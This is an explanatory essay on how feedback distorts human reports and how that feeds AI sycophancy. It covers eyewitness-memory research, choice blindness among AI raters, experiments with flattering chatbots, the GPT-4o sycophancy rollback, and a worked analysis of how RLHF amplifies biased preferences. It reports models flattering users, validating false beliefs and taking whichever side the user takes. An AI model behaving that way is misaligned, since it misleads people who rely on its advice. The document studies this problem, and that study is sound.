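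McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the screwdriver from the test and asked people to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the text had erased the memory of the hammer, misled people would have had to guess, and should have done much worse than people who weren't misled. They scored 72%, against 75% for the others. Most of the original effect had come from people who didn't remember the tool and relied on the text, or who trusted the text over their own memory.

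This didn't settle the matter, because people can also come to believe they saw something they only read about. Stephen Lindsay (1990) told participants before the test that any relevant detail in the text was wrong, so they had reason to leave those details out. They did so when the slides and the text had been easy to tell apart. But when the two had come close together and two days had passed, some people still reported the false details as things they had seen. They had lost track of where the details came from, and weren't just being polite to the experimenter, since he had told them not to trust the text.

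Other witnesses can be as persuasive as a text. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair videos of the same event, involving a young woman in an office, filmed from different angles. Some details were visible in only one video, but the participants thought they had both seen the same one. Each person later described the event alone. Of those who had first discussed it with their partner, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have got from that partner.

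Psychologists call this memory conformity. People gave their accounts alone, so they probably weren't mainly trying to avoid an argument. But someone who reports a partner's detail may reasonably assume the partner had a better view, and only some will believe they saw it themselves. The police get the same statement either way, and two matching accounts can look like independent confirmation even though the detail came from one witness.

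This distinction affects how a report can be corrected. Asking a witness what she saw before she talked to someone else may recover her own memory if she has only deferred to that person, but it will get the same wrong answer if she now believes she saw the detail. Suppose the man with the bleeding has told his wife about it and she says, "It's only been a few days, hasn't it?" He might type "a few days" to the chatbot because he trusts her sense of time, or because he now remembers it that way. Asking him to be honest wouldn't help in either case, but asking him to check his calendar for the date of the first stain could.

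Severe stress doesn't protect a memory from suggestion. Morgan, Loftus and others reported in 2013 that survival-school trainees who received false information after their interrogation often repeated it later, including false details about the interrogator's appearance.

### "Good, you identified the suspect"

A detective can also change a witness's account without mentioning the crime. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs that didn't include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them that they had identified the suspect and told others nothing.

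People who heard the confirming remark later said they had been more certain when they made the choice. They also said they had had a better view of the gunman, paid more attention and found it easier to pick him out. The remark came after all of this, so it couldn't have improved anyone's view of the video. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect.

People probably don't keep a record of how sure they felt or how well they could see, so when someone asks, they work it out from what they know at that moment. The effect may therefore not involve a damaged memory. A witness who has just learned that she identified the right man can reasonably conclude that she saw him well. Wells and Bradfield found that the effect shrank when people had thought about their certainty before they heard the remark, which is what we would expect if they otherwise had no answer ready.

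This is awkward for the courts because the US Supreme Court told judges in the 1970s to weigh, among other things, how well a witness had been able to see, how closely she had paid attention and how certain she was. One friendly remark can raise her own estimate of all three. A nod or a relieved smile could do the same without the detective realising it, so many psychologists want the line-up to be run by someone who doesn't know which person is the suspect.

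Chatbots routinely tell users they have made a good point or asked the right question. If users later rate how well they understood an explanation, that praise might raise their ratings in the same way. These experiments did not test this, but in both situations people judge their own performance after being told how well they did.

### How far to trust confidence

John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in a 2017 review that a witness's confidence in her first identification is a good guide to its accuracy, provided that the police conduct the line-up properly. Psychologists had told courts for many years that confidence was a poor guide. In a proper line-up, there is only one suspect, who doesn't stand out; the witness knows the culprit may be absent; the officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect; and the witness says at once how sure she is. When people in the laboratory studies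 that Wixted and Wells reviewed identified a suspect with high confidence under these conditions, they were right about 97% of the time.

A witness's first, uncontaminated judgement is informative because she has little to go on except how well the face matches her memory. A strong match makes her confident and likely to be right. By the trial, she may have learned that the police charged the man she picked, that another witness picked him too, and that the prosecutor believes her. She has also seen his face again, in the line-up and perhaps in the newspaper, so it looks familiar for reasons unconnected with the crime. All this raises her confidence whether or not her first judgement was right.

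The law professor Brandon Garrett read the trial records of 161 people whom witnesses had identified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of the cases, witnesses testified that they had been unsure earlier. Garrett later sat on the committee that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), which recommended that police write down how confident a witness is, in her own words, when she first identifies someone.

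Outside information can influence a witness even before the first line-up. The textbook chapter *Eyewitness Testimony* describes a murder case in which a victim's sister saw a newspaper photograph of a man named as a suspect, and the police later showed her his picture among others. Her confidence at that point could have come from the newspaper.

Several psychologists think Wixted and Wells's conclusion is risky in practice. Shari Berkowitz, Garrett, Kimberly Fenn and Loftus replied in *Convicting with confidence?* that police often don't meet these conditions, and that confident witnesses still make mistakes. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer (2019) warned against using an average from many witnesses to decide whether one witness is right.

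The average also depends on how often the police's suspect is guilty. Suppose witnesses confidently identify the suspect in 40% of line-ups where he is guilty and in 1% of line-ups where he is innocent. If the suspect is guilty in half of 1,000 line-ups, witnesses will confidently identify 200 guilty people and 5 innocent people, so 98% of confident identifications will be correct. If the suspect is guilty in only 100 of them, witnesses will confidently identify 40 guilty people and 9 innocent people, so 82% will be correct. The witnesses are equally good at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones in both cases, but in the second case the police put people in line-ups on weaker evidence.

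Extreme stress may further weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In Morgan's survival-school study, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025), people who were absolutely positive were no more likely to be right than those who had some doubt. But Pezdek and two colleagues reported in 2020 that stress lowered accuracy in their experiment without weakening that link. The safest conclusion is that a witness's early confidence is useful evidence when the procedure is clean, and that later confidence often reflects what the witness has heard since.

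### Explaining a choice someone else made

No one has run these experiments on people who rate AI answers, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes fairly close. It uses a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants missed 87% of the switches.

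Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each saw 20 pairs of AI answers from a public set of preference data and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant one answer on a new page, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. On four of these pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or indicate whether this one had been on the left or the right.

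Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page instead showed a competing answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

People were less oblivious than the 91% rate of undetected swaps suggests. Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons by the answer each referred to, then checked the results by hand.

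| What the written reason referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer they had rejected, now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 reasons in the third row clearly show people defending an answer they had rejected. In the 69 cases above them, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they still remembered something about it. Some may have written from memory without reading the page closely, and others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though the question may have made them suspicious.

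Keeping quiet would be a kind of compliance. Someone doing a short paid task has little reason to dispute the website's record of what she clicked, and may worry that a complaint will delay her payment. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a company, because a rater who notices a mistake and doesn't report it leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice. That is true of a real recording error, but whether raters notice matters for the remedy, since a button marked "I didn't choose this" might help only those who do.

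Wu's experiment gives companies a reason to be careful with raters' written justifications. A fluent explanation doesn't prove that a rater had that reason when she chose, or even that she chose the answer she is explaining. People spent about as long explaining undetected swaps as real choices, and wrote about as much, so a company couldn't have used either measure to spot the swaps.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong. Participants chose before the swap, with both answers in front of them, and in ordinary rating work the company stores that choice. Many platforms also keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. Some of the answers may also have been so similar or so mediocre that people had hardly any preference to remember. Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording, and participants agreed with the original raters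 just 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

The share of swaps that go undetected is also less certain than Wu's range of 86% to 94% suggests, because that range treats the 200 swaps as if they came from 200 people. The 18 objections came from only 11 of the 50 participants, so a different group of 50 could have produced a noticeably different figure.

The task wasn't frightening, and nobody had a personal stake in which answer was better. Wu tested whether people keep track of a choice, not whether fear or hope changes it. A man who picks a reassuring answer about his own bleeding might remember his choice much better than someone with no stake remembers preferring one paragraph about Lucifer. He might also be quicker to invent a respectable reason for it.

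Wu didn't ask participants to choose between the same answers again, so the experiment can't show whether defending a rejected answer made anyone like it more. Wu cites a 2014 study of faces, by the researchers who devised the technique, which suggests that it could. In that study, people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

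## What has been measured in feedback on AI answers

Wu's participants had no personal stake in which answer was better. Other researchers have asked people to judge AI answers about their own quarrels and worries, and AI companies have studied the ratings users give in ordinary conversations. These studies show what people reward when an AI talks to them about themselves, though none examined frightened patients choosing between two answers.

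### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

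In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, when the AI took their side than when it disapproved.

| What people reported | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
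|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, flattering replies made them feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing their own behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality.

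In the cancer survey, nobody had recorded what the doctors said. But Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the replies each person read, so the content of the replies must have caused the difference in ratings.

It is harder to show that the higher ratings were mistaken. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is only a rough standard, because Reddit readers have their own norms. The real conflicts have no standard, so someone who came away surer that she was right may have been right.

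*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes tests that presented 11 models with the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side the user took. They couldn't have been right both times, so their support gave the user no information about who had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to that kind of support.

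Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. They often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective changed their views more. They rated the same reply higher and trusted it more when they believed a human had written it than when they believed an AI had, but it influenced them no more. A poor rating therefore doesn't mean that an answer had little effect on the rater.

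The gap in quality ratings was narrowest when people discussed their own conflicts, although it should have been widest there if having a personal stake increased the bias. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Some had people read a single reply, while others had them chat for eight rounds, and people know far more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. To measure the effect of a personal stake, researchers would have to show the same answers to people with and without one.

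### Flattery compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their participants may have enjoyed being told they were right or resented being told they were wrong. A model trained on the participants' ratings would learn to add praise in the first case and to avoid criticism in the second.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found signs of resentment. They made four versions of an AI assistant from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The other two were told to be supportive, one mildly and the other even if that meant compromising on the facts. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.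 Another 198 people used a version to get feedback on emails they had written.

People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. The two supportive versions did no better than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version already matched users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one standard test, so extra flattery may have made little difference. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

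In a separate test, Naveed and Fain measured how well each version held to a correct answer when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. The participants who rated the versions never saw those answers, and the policy questions they discussed had no correct answer, so their low ratings of the accuracy-first version were a response to how it argued. That version was unpopular but no less useful in the email task, where the final emails could be graded and were about equally good whichever version people had used.

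In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI, which set out several points of view without taking sides. In one of their studies, 391 people described a personal situation, discussed it with either the neutral AI or a flattering one, and rated the support they received. The flattering AI scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued. The two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

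This suggests that people can separate comfort from information when a researcher asks about each, but may confuse the two when the question is general. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI, those who talked to a flattering AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than those who talked to a neutral one did. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Agreement can therefore earn higher ratings than neutrality for weeks, at least when people discuss their own lives.

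Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

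As with the people who wanted GPT-4o back, the choice may have accurately reflected what someone wanted without being a judgment of the advice.

A further experiment makes it less clear how much flattery itself changed people's judgement of their conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, found among 1,099 people that one conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more, or make them less willing to see that person's point of view, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. But flattery could still have affected willingness to apologise, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them.

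### Ratings from real conversations

People in experiments know that a researcher will read their answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ratings that people gave of their own accord. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model then classified each one by whether it could distort the user's

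- beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot;
- values, for example when a user repeatedly asked the AI to decide who was right or whether they were a good person;
- actions, for example when a user let the AI script messages to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it didn't arise merely because people give more thumbs up when they talk about personal matters.

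Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval was again above average. When they had acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that weren't really theirs, it was well below average. Many of these users expressed regret, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

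The method of classification probably produced some of this contrast. The model identified bad actions partly from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are already pleased. It is also plausible that people dislike a harmful conversation once they notice the harm, and that those left with false beliefs don't object because they don't know the beliefs are false. That would fit the cancer patients who were satisfied and mistaken.

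The ratings have other limits. Each applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the first twenty replies and barely noticed the harmful one. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who disliked the AI's manner may also have left without giving a rating, while those who enjoyed it stayed and gave one. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users found these conversations noticeably unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower. This is fair, but it suggests only that users didn't mind the conversations much, not that they prefer to be misled.

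The worst cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. A company that looks only at its average rating could miss a problem concentrated in the conversations where people have the most at stake.

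The mix of people who give feedback may also change. Signs of vulnerability and potential distortion became more common in rated interactions over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New models came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether they were the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer people may have had reason to complain as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

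A company's reward model doesn't necessarily favour the answers that users approve of. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from groups of increasing size. If the reward model had favoured distorting answers, their share of the picks should have risen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed. The reward model's training to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers may have counteracted the bias in raw approval, but it didn't make the model penalise distorting answers. The AI model that classified the answers was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

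The timing of a rating also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots already in public use, found that people tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. Meta's users similarly left hearts as a warm goodbye. A model trained to predict such ratings may learn to score pleasantries highly even when they had nothing to do with why the user was satisfied.

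The team also found that users often skipped the thumbs up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, and gave it later to the final, concrete answer. Models trained on the ratings then favored long answers over clarifying questions. This is some of the first evidence that feedback could teach an AI not to ask about a missing fact, such as a father's bowel cancer. Users may skip the thumbs up because a question feels like an unfinished answer, and not necessarily out of fear or embarrassment. The team concluded that predicted user ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target.

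### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had already used such ratings in training. It released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

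The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes OpenAI had made. The company had also altered how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

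User approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, though none of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

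If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings, so the test isn't an independent check, however many people take part. Measuring sycophancy directly would have helped. Giving more weight to the testers might also have helped, since they were judging the model's behaviour rather than receiving its advice.

OpenAI's explanation is a judgement made soon after the event. The company wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to test whether the sycophancy disappeared. Feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring that weekend, and it helped the company spot the problem. The case is good evidence that favourable ratings can accompany a change that a company later regrets, but weaker evidence about how much of the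 change the ratings caused.

### Would distress change what paid raters prefer?

Paid raters don't receive the advice they judge, but their choices can reward agreement too. Naveed and Fain cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* describes similar research in which preference datasets rewarded answers that protected the user's self-image. These findings are about how answers relate to the user's views, and don't show how the raters felt.

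Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and are slow to move on to practical help. The strain might come from the prompts themselves or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent material.

The argument draws on the ideas from psychology that people use their current mood as a clue to how good something is and that distress makes them seek closeness and safety. This is a reasonable guess, but strain could also have the opposite effect. A rater who has read about suicide all day might become numb or impatient and prefer the shorter, more practical answer.

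Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The more distressing material raters have worked with, the more they will prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. The pattern will be strongest in a model's answers to prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in its answers to factual questions.
3. Models trained with different raters under different working conditions will differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
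4. When a user is in distress, affected models will offer much more validation than redirection, meaning suggestions, resources or help with solving the problem.
5. When a message could call for either a refusal or emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models will lean towards support instead of a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it would require records that companies keep private. The others are about models, whose behaviour could have many causes. For the second, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with the alternative that a model has become equally warm on every topic. But a company might deliberately train its model to comfort the bereaved and answer factual questions plainly. That model would fit the prediction even if all its raters had been calm.

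The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and messages on the border between support and refusal. A researcher would collect at least five answers to each prompt from every model, and run the test both with and without standing instructions. Software would then measure features such as how early validation appears and how often the answer hedges. One measure compares validation with redirection:

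(number of validating sentences + 1) / (number of redirecting sentences + 1)

An answer with five validating sentences and one suggestion to see a counsellor scores 6/2, or 3. If the hypothesis is right, answers to people in distress should score well above 1, and answers to neutral questions should score close to 1. For the prompts about trauma and loneliness, the audit also compares the models' answers with people's replies to similar messages on support forums. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these forums often encourage validation, which could make a model's answers look less unusual than they are.

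Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their hypothesis. They plan to try the measures first on three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, saved at successive stages of training. This would show whether the measures are reliable and can detect differences between the stages. It could not show that distressed raters caused those differences, because another AI, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3. A better test, which they suggest as later work subject to ethical review, would randomly assign people to a stressful or a neutral task before they compare answers.

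### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers have measured how consistently people rate, but not how distressed they are. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two public datasets that use scales from 0 to 100. People scored AI answers in PRISM, and 100 people scored how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms.

Some people gave very different scores to nearly identical content. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three ordinary chatbot greetings in reply to "Hello". Another rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and a reworded request for much the same thing 0. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two closely similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases.

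Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in PluriHarms into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. If inconsistency were only carelessness, the two halves should have given similar scores on average. The researchers then simulated a small rating project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority view on whether it scored above 50 for harm. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

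The result shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label, but it is less dramatic than it sounds, because leaving out the inconsistent raters removed half of the group. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some labels were evidently so close to the cutoff that almost any change of raters could have changed them.

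The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are. For each topic, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the variation in a person's scores on that topic with the variation expected in a random selection of that person's scores. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a student's question about how computer viruses spread and 100 to a request for a working virus, while another gives both 95. The first rater may look inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. The second looks consistent and also rates the topic as more harmful overall. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

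It isn't clear that removing the inconsistent raters improved the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that it did, and they say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Age, politics, education and several psychological measures explained little of the difference in consistency between raters. The datasets don't record how people felt while rating, so distress may or may not have contributed to the contradictions.

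## How a distorted report changes the reward model and the AI's behaviour

Nobody has measured how much fear shifts people's choices between AI answers. But if we assume a size for that shift, we can work out how it would affect the result of training.

Suppose calm people in the man's position would split evenly between the answer that reassures and the answer that urges a test. One recorded choice in five comes from someone who is frightened, and frightened people choose reassurance 65% of the time. The share choosing reassurance is then

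0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%

The reward model has only the 53% to learn from. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that share corresponds to a gap between the two scores equal to the natural logarithm of 0.53/0.47, or about 0.12. Calm people's choices would have produced no gap.

Training then raises the policy's average score, minus the penalty for moving away from its starting point. The policy that does best on this measure has a simple form:

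new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

The odds of the reassuring answer against the other one are therefore multiplied by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, that is e^1.2, or about 3.3. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often will end up giving the reassuring one 77% of the time. This is a shift of 27 percentage points, caused by fear changing three choices in every hundred.

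The result depends heavily on λ.

| λ | Odds of reassurance multiplied by | Share of reassuring answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% |

When λ is 1, the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as people chose them. Smaller values exaggerate the more popular answer's lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a developer drops the penalty and a 51% to 49% preference produces a model that always gives the majority's answer.

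This exaggeration would happen without any fear, and it can work against reassurance. Suppose 60% of calm people prefer the answer that urges a test. With λ at 0.1 and no fear in the data, the model gives the reassuring answer 1.7% of the time. If fear raises the share of people choosing reassurance from 40% to 43%, the model reassures 5.6% of the time, which is a small change in behaviour. But if fear is strong and common enough to raise that share to 52%, the model reassures 69% of the time. A directional error changes the model's behaviour most when it changes which answer most people choose, or when people would otherwise be evenly split.

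These calculations simplify training. A real model chooses among far more than two possible answers. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it might miss a three-point shift on one prompt, or it might find the same shift across thousands of health questions and learn to score soothing phrases highly. Training also stops before the model reaches the ideal policy. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. The result also depends on how often the model gives the reassuring answer at the start. With λ at 0.1, a model that started at 1% would rise only to about 3%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who set out this chain of steps for raters under strain, say the size of the effect in real systems still has to be measured.

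### Raters who shift together

We have assumed so far that people become frightened independently of one another. In practice, a news story about a celebrity's bowel cancer might alarm thousands of users in the same week, and a distressing batch of prompts might affect a whole office of raters.

This doesn't change the expected share of 53%. That share is an average of each person's chance of choosing reassurance, and an average of chances is the same whether people vary together or separately. What changes is how far one company's data is likely to land from 53%. If each person supplies one choice, and people fall into equal groups, then

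effective number of people = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example has 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 gives their figure, the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. Chance would typically move the result by 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters, but by 7.2 points with 48.

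A company usually collects its data once, so it gets a single result from this wider range. A typical low result would show 46% choosing reassurance, and a typical high one 60%. With λ at 0.1, the trained model would reassure about 16% of the time in the low case and 98% in the high case. The company might also struggle to notice the problem, because raters who shift together still agree with each other. No one has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers, so the correlation of 0.1 used here is a guess.

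### When training makes a model more agreeable

When there are only two possible answers, training makes the one with the higher score more likely. Real answers vary in many ways besides whether they agree with the user, and Shapira and colleagues work out when training will increase agreement in this broader case. They consider prompts that convey a false belief. For example, the man might write that he is sure it's only piles, and some of the model's possible answers would agree with him while others would correct him.

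Take a large sample of answers from the model before training, and give each one a weight of e^(score/λ). Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

Agreement is 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance is positive when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others, and training then makes the model agree more. (Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/λ, and use λ for a penalty on agreement.)

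The formula reproduces the worked example. The reassuring answer has a weight of 3.3 and the other a weight of 1, and each makes up half the sample. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (3.3 − 1), or about 0.58, and the average weight is about 2.16. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.27, which raises the share of reassuring answers from 50% to 77%. The product 0.5 × 0.5 also shows why the starting model matters. If the model initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the product would be 0.01 × 0.99, and even a reward model that favoured agreement would raise that rate only slightly.

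When λ is large, training is gentle and a simpler test is enough. Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If this gap is positive, gentle training increases agreement.

The result of harder training depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average score. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining corrections, which are unusually kind and clear, score 3. Agreement then scores 0.7 higher on average. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with λ at 2 raises that to 55%. Harder training, with λ at 0.5, lowers it to 15%, because the model learns to give the kind, clear corrections.

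The gap in scores depends only on people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, we convert the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, as we did with the 53%. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly, the average of these log-odds over all the pairs equals the mean reward gap. If the model describes them only roughly, the average has to be big enough to outweigh the error.

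Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower than corrections on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly reassuring, and 60% of people prefer them to a correction. The other one in ten tells the man to ignore any bleeding for the rest of his life, and only one person in a thousand prefers it to a correction. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But the mild ones score 0.4 above a correction and the extreme ones score 6.9 below, so the average gap is −0.3.

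Although this exception means that a majority for agreement may not be sufficient in theory, a developer who found one would still have good reason to worry. In the example, very gentle training, with λ at 10, lowers agreement from 50% to 49.7%, but agreement rises to 57% with λ at 1 and to 98% with λ at 0.1, because the model stops giving the dreadful answer and keeps the mildly reassuring ones.

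### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a gap. In some of their prompts, a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, for example asking whether muscle can turn into fat and suggesting that it can. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to be accurate, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models.

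On 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. On those prompts, they would have rewarded a model for confirming the mistake. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers optimises the score more strongly, much as lowering λ does. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction.

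The prediction was correct in both directions, but it was easy to meet because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because a model told to support the user will probably sound more encouraging, and the reward models may have rewarded that tone more than the agreement. Some prompts were poor tests of truthfulness. In one, the user asks for the AI's favourite colour and guesses blue. A wrong guess about muscle and fat is also very different from a hope of not having cancer.

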